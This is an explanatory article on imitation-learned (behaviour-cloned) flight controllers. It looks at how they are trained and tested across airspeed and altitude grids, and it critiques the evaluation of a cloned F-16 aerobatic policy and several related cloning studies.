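# Cloned pilot policies outside their demonstrated flight conditions: testing across airspeed and altitude, and methods of assurance

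## What is a cloned pilot policy, and what is its demonstration envelope?

A cloned pilot policy is a flight controller trained to imitate a human pilot or an existing autopilot. An engineer records the aircraft's motion and the pilot's commands, and a learning algorithm fits a function, now usually a neural network, that produces similar commands from similar flight data. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a machine learning system learns a skill from demonstrations.

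One use of a cloned pilot policy is as a simulated opponent for fighter pilots in training. A clone of an experienced pilot might make a better adversary than the current computer-controlled aircraft, which often behave too simply to be realistic, according to Strand, Gorton and Bråthen (2025), in *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*. An earlier version of their survey, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* by Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), adds that instructors end up controlling many of the opponents' actions by hand.

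Aircraft designers measure the agility of a new design by having pilots fly it in a simulator. They want clones because few pilots can fly at the edge of an aircraft's ability, and the design keeps changing. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024), Goktas Sever, Demir and colleagues used recordings from Turkish Aerospace Industries to build a model that could repeat a pilot's aerobatic manoeuvres when no pilot was available.

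Cloned policies can also serve as autopilots, where mistakes are more serious than in a simulated opponent because they can lead to the loss of an aircraft rather than a spoiled exercise. *FalconWing* (2025) describes a policy that lands a small fixed-wing aircraft using camera images, cloned from a conventional controller that had access to the aircraft's exact state. *PILOT* (2026) uses a network to imitate a planner that solves an optimisation problem during flight, because the network needs far less computation.

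### The first flying clones

Pilot cloning is older than today's neural networks. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues logged people's control actions in a flight simulator and turned the logs into an autopilot. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, make two turns, line up with the runway, descend and land. Whenever one of them moved a control, the simulator recorded the action and the state of the aircraft, producing about 90,000 events in all.

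A program called C4.5 then used the logs to build decision trees, which are nested if–then rules. Each of the flight's seven stages had four trees, one each for the elevator, rollers (the ailerons, which bank the aircraft), thrust and flaps. One take-off rule was, in effect, to wait until the aircraft was moving and then pull back on the stick until the nose had risen past a set angle.

The autopilots worked. They flew more smoothly than the people they copied because C4.5 pruned away many of the pilots' slips and corrections. But Bain and Sammut write that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of the training data. They blamed the rules, which linked situations to actions without representing the goal, so a clone in a new situation could not work out which action would achieve it.

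### States, commands and the loss

A *state* is the list of numbers that describes the aircraft at one instant, such as its airspeed, attitude, rotation rates and position. A *command* is a setting of the controls, typically throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder. The *policy* is the function from state to command, and the *expert* is the person or system whose commands the policy copies.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise. In practice, demonstrators are not always very proficient. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes an earlier clone for learning from ordinary users of a flight-simulator game.

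Suppose a recording holds N pairs, each consisting of a state sᵢ and the command aᵢ that the expert gave there. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy π with the smallest mean squared error:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The sum runs over all N pairs, and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two command vectors. Goktas Sever and colleagues trained with this loss, as did *FalconWing*.

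A human pilot responds to what the aircraft was doing some time earlier. Bain and Sammut put this delay at one second or more for sudden events. To account for the delay, the 1992 team paired each command with an earlier state and built the same lag into the finished autopilot.

If two experts give different commands in the same state, the policy with the lowest squared error outputs their average, which may be a command that neither would give. One of the 1992 pilots might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, so the team built a separate autopilot for each pilot.

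The formula compares commands one state at a time, in states that the expert reached. It has no term for the aircraft's motion, so it does not measure where a slightly wrong command would send the aircraft next. A policy can therefore have a very low loss and still fly very badly. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), cloned policies that looked nearly perfect on held-out recordings completed none of their 60 missions.

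The *demonstration envelope* is the part of the state space that the recordings visited. Inside it, the training loss penalises the policy for departing from the expert's commands. Just outside it, a smooth policy often still gives sensible commands, since nearby states tend to call for similar ones. Further out, the commands depend on how the network extrapolates, and there is no training data there to make them safe.

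DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard way to widen the demonstration envelope. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) because a clone's mistakes carry it into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. An ordinary clone flies first, with the expert taking the controls part of the time if necessary, and the expert supplies the command it would have given in each state the clone reached. The algorithm adds these states and commands to the earlier data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process with the new policy. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

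DAgger requires an expert that can supply the correct command on request. A conventional controller can do this for any state, but a human pilot would have to judge what stick movement they would have made in a flight they were not flying. *FalconWing* used a simpler method for the same purpose. Its expert flew with mild random noise added to the controls, so the aircraft strayed a little from its ideal path, but the training data recorded the expert's noise-free command as the correct one.

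### Why engineers test over airspeed and altitude

The demonstration envelope is a property of the data, whereas the *flight envelope* is the range of airspeed, altitude and load within which the aircraft can fly safely. Load is the force on the airframe as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and it rises in a hard turn or pull-up. The wing stalls if the aircraft flies too slowly, and the structure or the controls may fail if it flies too fast. A set of demonstrations normally covers only part of the flight envelope.

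A *trim condition* is a steady flight state in which the forces and moments on the aircraft balance, such as level flight at 750 ft/s and 15,000 feet. Manoeuvres are easy to start from a trim condition because the aircraft holds that state until the controls move. A *test grid* is a set of trim conditions at regular steps of airspeed and altitude, and the tester flies the policy from each one.

Airspeed and altitude are the usual axes because together they largely determine how strongly the air acts on the aircraft. NASA's *Velocity Effects* uses Newton's second law to show that aerodynamic force is proportional to dynamic pressure, q = ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is airspeed. Altitude affects dynamic pressure through density, which falls from 0.0017556 slugs per cubic foot at 10,000 feet to 0.0012673 at 20,000 feet, according to McGraw Hill's *Standard Atmosphere, English Engineering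 Units* (2005).

An aircraft flying at 900 ft/s and 10,000 feet has a dynamic pressure of ½ × 0.0017556 × 900², or about 711 pounds per square foot. At 600 ft/s and 20,000 feet, the dynamic pressure is about 228 pounds per square foot. If everything else is equal, a given deflection of the elevator, the hinged surface that pitches the nose up or down, therefore produces roughly three times the force in the faster, lower flight. The higher speed contributes a factor of 2.25 and the denser air a factor of about 1.4.

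A policy could not compensate just by dividing its elevator commands by three, because the air also damps the pitching motion. This damping grows with density times speed, whereas the elevator's force grows with density times speed squared. Between the two conditions the damping roughly doubles while the elevator's force triples, so the aircraft's response changes in timing as well as strength.

Two other quantities also matter. The first is *Mach number*, which is airspeed divided by the speed of sound. The speed of sound falls as the air gets colder. As an aircraft approaches Mach 1, the air around it compresses and shock waves can form on the wing and tail. These effects change how much force a given deflection produces. Dynamic pressure alone does not capture this change, as the two middle rows below show.

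| Airspeed (ft/s) | Altitude (ft) | Dynamic pressure (lb/ft²) | Mach number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10,000 | 711 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 316 | 0.56 |
| 706 | 20,000 | 316 | 0.68 |
| 600 | 20,000 | 228 | 0.58 |

*Angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so an aircraft needs a higher angle of attack when dynamic pressure is low. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. An aircraft at the low-speed, high-altitude corner of a grid is closer to that angle, so a pull on the stick that is harmless elsewhere may stall it.

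Altitude also doesn't determine air density exactly. Talay (1975) notes in *Introduction to the Aerodynamics of Flight* that real air varies with temperature, pressure and humidity. On a day 20 °C warmer than the standard atmosphere model assumes, air at the model's pressure for 10,000 feet is about 7 per cent less dense than the model gives.

Conventional autopilots handle changes in airspeed and altitude by *gain scheduling*. A gain is how much control the autopilot applies per unit of error, for instance degrees of elevator per degree of pitch error. A gain that suits slow flight at high altitude may make the aircraft overshoot and oscillate in fast flight at low altitude, while one that suits fast, low flight may leave it sluggish when slow and high. Engineers therefore work out suitable gains at many trim conditions and store them in a table, and the autopilot interpolates between the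 entries as its measured airspeed and altitude change.

A cloned network has no gain-schedule table unless someone adds one. It has to learn how the gains should change with flight condition from the demonstrations, which it can do only if they vary in airspeed and altitude and its inputs let it tell the conditions apart. Even if the expert schedules its gains perfectly, recordings from a single trim condition show only what it did there. Many policies would fit those recordings equally well but command different control inputs at twice the dynamic pressure.

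### Demonstrated, tested and intended

Saying that a policy "covers 600 to 900 ft/s" can mean that the expert flew at those speeds in the training data, that someone has tested the finished policy at them, or that the policy is supposed to work at them. These three ranges can differ.

The demonstrated states lie along the paths that the aircraft took while the expert was flying. These paths fill little of the many-dimensional state space, so a state can lie between two of them without being on either. The tested conditions are those in which somebody has flown the policy and checked the outcome. They may fall on the demonstrated paths, between them or well beyond them. The conditions of intended use are those the policy is meant to handle in service, and engineers call a written statement of them the *operational design domain*, or ODD.

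A cloned policy's test results apply only to the conditions tested. In *PILOT*, the clone flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through sparse and moderately crowded obstacle courses without a failure, though it passed closer to the obstacles than its expert did. The paper cautions that this record "does not establish safety outside the evaluated conditions". Those conditions did not include changes in altitude, because a separate controller held it constant throughout.

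The intended region is the hardest to write down. Gorton and colleagues think it is infeasible to predict every condition that may come up in training, even for simulated opponents in an exercise designed by an instructor.

A grid of airspeeds and altitudes also describes the tests incompletely, because it gives only the conditions at the start of each flight. The policy flies most of a test such as a Split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a descending half-loop, at conditions other than the starting ones. Goktas Sever and colleagues used a grid from 10,000 to 20,000 feet for a simulated F-16 fighter, so a Split-S that starts at 10,000 feet goes below the grid's lowest altitude as soon as the descent begins.

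The grid also varies very few of the quantities that matter. Goktas Sever and colleagues recorded twelve variables for the aircraft's motion: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side), three attitude angles, three rotation rates and three position coordinates. Heading and the two horizontal position coordinates do not affect the aerodynamics, which leaves nine.

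A grid of level trim conditions varies two of those nine variables, airspeed and altitude. Trim determines the other seven, since the wings must be level, the rates of rotation must be zero, and the angle of attack must give enough lift to balance the weight. Steps of 50 ft/s between 600 and 900 ft/s give seven airspeeds, so adding seven altitudes would make 49 starting points. A grid with seven values of all nine variables would have about 40 million, many of them states the aircraft could never reach or survive.

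The nine variables do not cover every condition that matters. Burning fuel changes the aircraft's weight and balance, and so its response to a command, without moving it on the grid. An upward gust of 50 ft/s adds nearly 5 degrees to the angle of attack of an aircraft flying at 600 ft/s, but at that moment its airspeed and altitude are almost unchanged. A chart of tested airspeeds and altitudes would therefore still place the aircraft at a point where the policy had passed its test.

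## How was one cloned fighter policy trained and tested over an airspeed and altitude grid?

Aircraft designers often have only a handful of expert recordings, all from one aircraft. Goktas Sever and colleagues at Istanbul Technical University and Turkish Aerospace Industries tried to use such recordings to train policies that could fly aerobatic manoeuvres from a wide range of airspeeds and altitudes. The aim goes back to Sever's master's thesis, *Fighter pilot behavior cloning and transferring to another aircraft* (2022), which aimed to produce a model that could replace pilots' demonstrations over the "full flight envelope" in a simulator.

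Goktas Sever and colleagues submitted a preprint in December 2023 and published the journal version in *Aerospace Science and Technology* in March 2025. The journal abstract repeats the preprint's main claim that the method produces a model that generalises across various trim conditions without more pilot data. The preprint's evidence comes from two manoeuvres, the Split-S and the Chandelle (a climbing turn that reverses the aircraft's direction).

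### Copying a controller that copies a pilot

The team wanted a policy for a Turkish Aerospace design, but they had few pilot flights on it and treated it as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. They therefore did most of the training on an open-source F-16 simulation, which could produce as many flights as they liked.

The roll rate P, pitch rate Q and yaw rate R throughout each of the pilot's recorded manoeuvres served as a reference signal. A conventional controller then flew the simulated F-16 from many different trim conditions, using these recorded rates as its targets each time.

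The controller used *nonlinear dynamic inversion*, or NDI, which works backwards from the motion it wants to the control deflections that would cause it. In its textbook form, the aircraft's rotation obeys

dω/dt = f(x) + G(x)u

Here ω holds the three rotation rates, x is the aircraft's state and u holds the deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The term f(x) is the angular acceleration the aircraft would have with those surfaces centred, and G(x) describes how strongly each surface acts. The controller chooses a desired angular acceleration ν, usually the reference's own acceleration plus a correction for any tracking error, and solves for the deflections:

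u = G(x)⁻¹(ν − f(x))

Because G(x) grows with dynamic pressure, the controller moves the elevator less in fast, low flight than in slow, high flight. This replaces a gain-schedule table, provided the controller's model of the aircraft is accurate.

The network learned to reproduce this controller's deflections, so the cloned "pilot" is partly a controller. The human supplied the pattern of rotation, and the NDI law computed the deflections needed to produce it at each airspeed and altitude. The data don't include anything the pilot would have done differently at another airspeed.

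That could matter a great deal in a Split-S. Suppose the pilot pulled through the half-loop at a steady 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. If we ignore gravity and hold airspeed constant, an aircraft at 600 ft/s would experience 3.7 g and follow a curve with a radius of 3,000 feet, losing 6,000 feet of altitude. At 900 ft/s, the same pitch rate would produce 5.6 g and a loss of 9,000 feet, so an aircraft that began at 10,000 feet would level out at 1,000. A human would probably pull harder or start higher, but the controller is designed only to match the rotation rates.

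The F-16 model may be inaccurate at the high-speed, low-altitude corner of the grid. Goktas Sever and colleagues attribute the model to a 1979 NASA study, *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, which drew on wind-tunnel tests and evaluated the aircraft in low-speed combat manoeuvring. The corner is at Mach 0.84, fast enough for shock-wave effects, and the team reports no check of the model's accuracy there. If the model leaves out those effects, a clone could track the reference perfectly at that corner and still be wrong for a real F-16.

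NASA's pilots also found problems at low airspeed. With the basic control system, large, rapid rolls could send the simulated aircraft into an uncontrolled pitching motion. The aircraft could also settle into a deep stall that was difficult to escape. Demonstrations of a competent controller smoothly tracking its reference are unlikely to include either event, so a clone that entered one would probably have no recovery to copy.

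### Which conditions did the team fly?

The preprint lists airspeeds from 600 to 900 ft/s in steps of 50 and altitudes from 10,000 to 20,000 feet in steps of 500. That makes 7 airspeeds and 21 altitudes, or 147 conditions, but the team reports only 56 simulations.

The 56 is probably not a misprint, because each simulation produced 705 samples and 56 × 705 is exactly the stated total of 39,480. Seven airspeeds at eight altitudes would make 56 simulations, but the altitudes, if evenly spaced, would be about 1,430 feet apart. Seven airspeeds at four altitudes, flown once for each manoeuvre, would also make 56, with the altitudes, again evenly spaced, more than 3,300 feet apart. It is unclear from the preprint which conditions the team flew.

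If the steps are right and the team skipped some combinations, at least 91 of the 147 conditions have no demonstration. Someone who wanted to use the policy at 850 ft/s and 11,500 feet could not find out whether a training flight started there, or how far away the nearest starting condition was.

For each sample, the simulator recorded 18 numbers: the twelve motion variables, the aircraft's normal acceleration, the positions of the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder, and the elapsed time. Altitude is one of the position coordinates, so a network that receives all 18 numbers has enough information to distinguish flight conditions.

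### The network and its input history

Both manoeuvres contain short, sharp control movements. The team looked for a network that could predict these peaks and found one in work at Uber, where researchers had used neural networks to forecast rare events such as disruption around holidays.

The network takes a window of 50 consecutive samples and processes it with *long short-term memory* (LSTM) layers. These carry information from one sample to the next, so the network can respond to how the flight has developed as well as to its latest instant. An encoder compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct the window from that list, while a separate branch uses the list to predict the control inputs. The reconstruction task is meant to make the list retain the important features of the aircraft's motion. A network trained to reproduce its own input is called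 an autoencoder.

A history helps with manoeuvres because the same attitude can call for different commands at different stages. But if the team fed all 18 recorded variables into the network, as their notation suggests, a history could also let the policy learn to pull the elevator a certain number of seconds into the manoeuvre. The controller followed the same rotation history from every starting condition, so the timing would have been much the same in every recording, and elapsed time would have predicted the commands almost as well as the aircraft's attitude. On an aircraft that rolled more slowly, a policy relying on elapsed time would begin its Split-S pull before the aircraft was fully upside down.

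The team scaled the data to between 0 and 1 before training. With the usual form of this scaling, an airspeed higher than any in the recordings becomes a number greater than 1. The network will still produce a command from that number, though it was never trained on inputs that large.

They used 70 per cent of the data for training, 25 per cent for validation and 5 per cent for testing, but do not explain how they divided it. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 samples. If they assigned windows at random, most test windows would be nearly identical to training windows, and a low test error would be almost no evidence of how the policy performs at unfamiliar airspeeds. If they kept whole flights together, the test set would contain about three of the 56 flights.

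### How Confidence-DAgger works

The plain clones drifted from the controller's path in both manoeuvres. Goktas Sever and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated as the aircraft reached states missing from the training data. To correct this, they used Confidence-DAgger (C-DAgger), a version of DAgger in which the NDI controller takes over when the clone tracks the reference badly.

At each moment the algorithm measures how far the aircraft's rotation rates are from the desired rates P_d, Q_d and R_d:

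Δ_P = |P_d − P|, Δ_Q = |Q_d − Q|, Δ_R = |R_d − R|

It then sets a switch, λ, using a number called the *confidence gain*, c_g. The switch is 1 if Δ_P < c_g P_d, Δ_Q < c_g Q_d and Δ_R < c_g R_d all hold, and 0 if any of them fails. The clone flies when λ is 1 and the controller flies when λ is 0. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm chooses the confidence gain that gives the clone the most flying time, summed over all the simulated flights, while keeping the aircraft in a set of stable states.
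2. It flies the manoeuvre from each trim condition, switching between clone and controller as the errors change.
3. It adds every state, together with the command flown there, to the training data.
4. It averages the three tracking errors over all time steps and all flights. If the average is below a chosen threshold, training ends. Otherwise the algorithm retrains the clone on the enlarged data and starts another round.

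The switching rule makes the permitted error proportional to the desired rate. With a gain of 0.2, a desired roll rate of 1.5 radians per second allows an error of 0.3, but a desired yaw rate of 0.02 allows an error of only 0.004. A yaw error above that limit is enough to switch control to the NDI law, even if roll and pitch are perfect. Taken literally, the printed rule also means the clone would never fly when a desired rate is zero or negative, as it would be in a roll to the left under the usual sign convention. The team's program presumably used the absolute value of the desired rate.

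A larger gain lets the clone make larger errors before it loses control, so maximising the clone's flying time tends to raise the gain to the limit set by the stability requirement. All the flights use the same gain, although an error that is harmless in fast flight might leave a slow aircraft close to a stall. The preprint does not give the gain's value.

Ordinary DAgger always stores the expert's command. According to the published listing, C-DAgger stores the command the aircraft received, which is the clone's own while the switch is at 1. Retraining on those commands teaches the clone to repeat what it already does. Only the stretches the controller flew contain corrections, so the new data don't correct errors small enough to stay within the tolerance.

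### Why the stopping test can miss a bad flight

The test that ends training averages over flights, time and all three axes, so the average can look good even when the policy performs very badly in one cell of the grid, meaning one combination of airspeed and altitude.

The team does not publish its threshold, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the average error is 0.05 radians per second in 55 of the 56 flights, and 0.6 in the other, where the aircraft tumbles. The overall average is 0.0598, so the policy would pass a threshold of 0.06 even though it loses control in one of its training conditions. The same problem can arise with any threshold on the overall average. Requiring every flight to pass would prevent it.

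Averaging error over time can also hide a failure within a flight. If an aircraft follows the reference closely for 95 per cent of a manoeuvre and departs from controlled flight at the end, its average error is still modest, particularly if only one axis has gone wrong.

Another weakness in the listing is that it averages errors from the mixed flights, in which the controller takes over whenever the clone strays too far. A clone that needs frequent takeovers can still meet the threshold, because the takeovers keep the error down. It would be safer to fly the clone alone from every condition before deciding to stop.

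### What the published errors show

Goktas Sever and colleagues compare the plain clone with the policies from two rounds of C-DAgger. The table below gives each policy's mean squared error in the rotation rates, averaged over the three axes. The last column gives the square root of that error in degrees per second.

| Manoeuvre | Policy | Mean squared error (rad²/s²) | Root mean square error (°/s) |
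|---|---|---|---|
| Split-S | Plain clone | 0.1540 | 22.5 |
| Split-S | C-DAgger, round 1 | 0.0152 | 7.1 |
| Split-S | C-DAgger, round 2 | 0.0111 | 6.0 |
| Chandelle | Plain clone | 0.0150 | 7.0 |
| Chandelle | C-DAgger, round 1 | 0.0197 | 8.0 |
| Chandelle | C-DAgger, round 2 | 0.0049 | 4.0 |

Squared error on the Split-S fell fourteenfold, with nearly all of the improvement coming in the first round. Performance on the Chandelle got worse before it got better, with roll error rising from 0.040 to 0.055 and pitch error from 0.0019 to 0.0034, while yaw error fell. The team writes that all components improved with each iteration, but their figures contradict this. Another round of training does not guarantee a better policy, which is a good reason to follow Ross and colleagues' advice and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

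Most of the remaining Split-S error is in roll, where the final policy is off by about 9 degrees per second. The mean squared error is the same whether the roll rate is alternately too high and too low by that amount, which may leave the wings nearly level, or too high throughout a ten-second manoeuvre, which leaves the aircraft banked 90 degrees away from where it should be. The measure also leaves out the height lost and the load on the airframe, which would decide whether a real aircraft survived the manoeuvre.

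### Does the policy generalise across the grid?

The team names one starting condition for these results, 750 ft/s at 15,000 feet, which is the centre of the grid. This is the easiest condition for a clone trained across the grid, because demonstrations surround it.

Dynamic pressure at the centre, 750 ft/s and 15,000 feet, is about 420 pounds per square foot. The elevator is about 1.7 times as effective at the fast, low corner as at the centre, and a little over half as effective at the slow, high corner. A policy that had learned to fly at the centre without learning how the aircraft's response changes elsewhere could have produced the same table.

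The stopping test gives some indirect evidence of wider competence. It used flights from all the training conditions, so a policy that passed must have flown tolerably in many of them, with the controller's help. But Goktas Sever and colleagues do not tabulate errors for individual grid cells or for conditions outside the grid. They also do not report leaving a block of airspeeds or altitudes out of training and then testing the policy there, which is the obvious way to find out whether it has learned how control should vary with flight condition. Their claim that the model generalises across various trim conditions may be true inside the grid, but the published numbers do not establish it.

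The preprint describes a policy for the "entire flight envelope", but the starting points cover only a block of medium-altitude conditions in one loading of one simulated aircraft. That block excludes take-off, landing and slow flight.

Later work at Turkish Aerospace, by different researchers, suggests that whether a policy can cope with a new starting altitude depends on the manoeuvre. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that learned by trial and error to follow a pilot's trajectory, so they were not clones. Training flights normally started at 4,000 feet. Policies that had learned a loop could also fly it from other altitudes, but changing the starting altitude distorted the barrel roll.

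They explain that flying a loop trains the policy across a wide range of altitudes, whereas a manoeuvre flown mostly at one height gives it little training at others. When they varied the starting altitude among 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 feet in some training sessions, the policies learned to handle the variation but took longer to train.

If the same holds for clones, the Split-S policy was trained on more low-altitude flight than its grid suggests, since every demonstration descends thousands of feet. But the low-altitude samples come from the later part of the pull-out, so none show how to begin the manoeuvre at that height.

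### Moving the policy to another aircraft

The F-16 policy was an intermediate step, which the team then adapted to the Turkish Aerospace design. They froze the network's LSTM layers, which held 976,402 of its 1,080,214 parameters, hoping to preserve what these had learned about aircraft in general. They retrained the remaining parameters on a single pilot demonstration of 669 samples, passing through it 2,000 times.

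The adapted policy flew the Split-S on the new aircraft with a mean squared error of 0.0052, lower than any of the Split-S results on the F-16. Its Chandelle error was 0.0226, which is 1.5 times that of the plain F-16 clone and more than four times that of the final C-DAgger policy. Its pitch error in the Chandelle was nine times the plain clone's, although Goktas Sever and colleagues describe the maneuver as closely matching that clone. These comparisons are rough because the policies flew different aircraft.

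The policy learned to control a new aircraft from one recording, which is useful for designers who cannot get more pilot time. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the team tested the policy at 750 ft/s and 15,000 feet, the trim point of the demonstration it had learned from. The frozen layers may have retained enough knowledge from the F-16 to handle other airspeeds and altitudes on the new aircraft, but the team does not report testing the policy at any of them.

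The team did report one test of a different kind of change, in which they made the new aircraft heavier and flew the policy again without retraining it. Both manoeuvres began smoothly, but the aircraft completed neither. The team does not say how much weight they added, so the failure might have followed a small change or a drastic one, and the result gives no safety margin.

A heavier aircraft needs more lift to follow the same curve, so it must fly at a higher angle of attack, and it may also rotate more slowly in response to the controls. The recorded variables do not include weight. A policy with a 50-sample history might be able to detect from the aircraft's sluggish response that something had changed, but it was not trained to do so because the weight never varied in its training data. The manoeuvre started smoothly, and small differences in response built up before the failure became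 visible, so a test that covers only the opening seconds could miss such a failure.

The team's remedy was to leave the cloned policy unchanged and train a second network to correct it. This network learned by reinforcement learning, trying out corrections in simulation and receiving a reward for keeping the rotation rates close to the pilot's. A simulation ended early if the rates strayed too far, so the correcting network earned more by staying on course for longer. The aircraft received the sum of the two outputs:

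command = cloned command + C × correction

The team set C to 0.1. The elevator moves 25 degrees each way, so the correcting network could add or subtract at most about 2.5 degrees. This limit kept it from overriding the clone and made learning easier, since the clone already flew the early part of the manoeuvre fairly well. Training took one to two hours.

With the correction, the heavier aircraft completed both manoeuvres. The team shows this only in plotted trajectories, with no table of tracking errors to compare with the earlier ones, and reports no other weights. They recommend a larger C when the new aircraft differs more from the old one, but acknowledge that this difference is hard to measure, so an engineer would have to find the right value by trial.

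The correction also requires training in a simulation of the changed aircraft. This suits a design office, where engineers know they have altered the model and can spend an hour or two retraining. It would not help a policy already in flight with an unexpected load, because the correcting network was trained before the flight to compensate for one particular increase in weight.

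## What happened when other cloned flight policies met conditions their data did not cover?

Other teams have cloned pilots and autopilots for aerobatic aircraft, fighters, airliners and small drones. They mostly tested each clone close to the conditions in its training data. Outside those conditions, results ranged from loss of control within seconds to an airliner autopilot working at three times the altitude of its only demonstration.

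### How choosing better examples narrowed the speed range

For *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) asked 25 amateurs, mainly students and professors, to fly the Extra 300S, an aerobatic aircraft, in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. The volunteers recorded 472 examples of three manoeuvres: the Split-S, the Immelmann (a half-loop upwards followed by a roll to upright) and the Half Cuban Eight (five-eighths of a loop, a roll to upright while diving at 45 degrees, and a pull-out into level flight).

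Some of the examples were poor, so the team scored each one by how closely it matched the ideal manoeuvre. The score for the Half Cuban Eight added up errors in heading, the roundness of the loop and the roll. The team then trained four policies for each manoeuvre, one on all the examples and the others on only the best 90, 75 and 60 per cent.

The Half Cuban Eight policy trained on the best 60 per cent of examples (about 94) flew the manoeuvre better than the other three policies, but it started only when the airspeed was close to 200 knots. The aircraft, an Extra 300S, needs only 140 knots to complete the half-loop, as the team had told the volunteers, and has a top speed of 240 knots. The policy could therefore start the manoeuvre in only about 40 knots of that 100-knot range, and the aircraft does not easily reach 200 knots in level flight.

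Freitas and colleagues call this strange and do not explain it. One plausible cause is that the score ignored airspeed. Entering the loop fast makes it easier to fly a round loop and hold a heading, so most of the slow entries may have been in the discarded 40 per cent. The team published the recordings, so someone could check this by comparing the entry speeds of the kept and discarded examples.

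The team chose the policy trained on the best 75 per cent instead. Their score could not have revealed the problem because it measures only completed manoeuvres, so a policy loses no marks for failing to begin one at 150 knots. Training on the best 60 per cent of examples also produced a worse Immelmann policy than training on the best 75 per cent, which the team attributed to overfitting or too little variety in the data.

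Each policy flew its manoeuvre five times from similar starting conditions. The team acknowledges that five runs are too few for detailed statistics. They are also a poor test across different speeds, since five flights from the same speed mostly show whether the policy is consistent at that speed. The 200-knot problem was easy to notice because nothing happened below that speed. If the policy had instead flown a slightly lopsided loop at 150 knots, five runs at a higher speed would not have revealed it.

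None of the policies received altitude as an input. The elevator network received the aircraft's forward speed, but at the same speed the elevator produces less force in thin air. This difference could affect the network's inputs only through the aircraft's response, such as a higher angle of attack.

In a final demonstration, the team chained the three manoeuvres into an aerobatic routine. The simulator's own autopilot flew straight and level for ten seconds between manoeuvres, partly so that the aircraft could regain speed. The routine worked, with some drift in heading, but the straight sections meant that no policy had to start wherever the previous one had finished.

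*Learn to Fly* (Medeiros, 2021), an earlier thesis at the same university, cloned the Immelmann on a simulated F/A-18 fighter. According to Freitas and colleagues, Medeiros specified an altitude at which the manoeuvre should end, and a network with LSTM memory generalised better than one without. Freitas and colleagues also gave their own policies a target altitude, but the aircraft did not reach it. Unlike the F/A-18, the Extra 300S lacks the thrust to keep climbing without losing speed, so its pilots could not have freely chosen the altitude at which a demonstrated Immelmann ended.

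### A clone that learned only the first minute

Shukla (2020), in *Learning and Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cloned a conventional autopilot for the Skyhunter, a foam drone weighing about 8.4 pounds. In simulation, the autopilot flew a racetrack around four waypoints at 300 feet and about 51 ft/s, with each lap taking roughly 140 to 150 seconds. The clone had to fly for 750 seconds, holding its altitude and airspeed in both straight flight and level turns.

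The plain clone reproduced the autopilot's recorded commands with almost no error but lost control after 16 seconds. Shukla next tried DAgger in its ordinary sequential form, letting the clone fly in each round until it lost control.

Flight times improved at first but later settled at 60 to 70 seconds, less than half a lap. Every flight started in the same place, so most of the new data came from the first minute, and the network overfitted to that part of the course. Shukla stopped after 239 rounds, with 608,000 examples in the training set. A few clones stayed in the air for the full 750 seconds, and would have passed a test that measured only flight time, but they flew far off course and steadily lost altitude.

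Starting each flight at a random point on the course should have spread the data more evenly, but the clone trained on these flights lasted only 48.5 seconds because its training examples contradicted each other. The autopilot needed time to settle after it was switched on, and until then it gave different commands from those it would give in the same state later in a flight.

Shukla then let the autopilot settle before handing control to the clone at a random time. This clone flew for more than 800 seconds and held its altitude, but it strayed as much as 267 feet from the course at one corner and rocked in pitch and roll.

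The most successful version trained the clone on a short stretch of the flight until its commands matched the autopilot's, then gradually lengthened the stretch. The resulting clone could fly the racetrack indefinitely. Training used 152,000 examples, a quarter as many as sequential DAgger had collected, so the source of the examples mattered more than their number.

That clone learned to fly one course at one height and one cruising speed. Its inputs included the distances to the four waypoints, so moving a waypoint would also have taken it outside its training data. Shukla later ran 15 flight tests of a neural network on the real Skyhunter, some in strong wind, but that network was trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests are not evidence about clones.

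### A clone moved to another aircraft

The Turkish team gave their F-16 policy a demonstration on the new aircraft before testing it there. Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency measured how a policy performs without such a demonstration. *Deep learning with limited data* (Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues, 2021) describes a clone of a human pilot that flew a simulated Gripen fighter around five waypoints spaced 15 kilometres apart. The aircraft had to pass within 250 metres of each.

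The team then replaced the Gripen with an F-22. *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning*, a master's thesis on the work, describes the new flight model as responding very differently to the controls. Without any F-22 training, the clone flew three laps and reached three out of 15 waypoints.

The researchers retrained the clone on increasing amounts of F-22 data and compared it with a new policy that had never flown the Gripen:

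| Share of the F-22 data used | Waypoints reached by the Gripen clone | Waypoints reached by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% | 27% |
| 75% | 100% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training first on the Gripen reduced the amount of F-22 data needed by about a quarter. This is useful when expert flights are expensive, but it would not help if the Gripen clone were used in the F-22 without further training.

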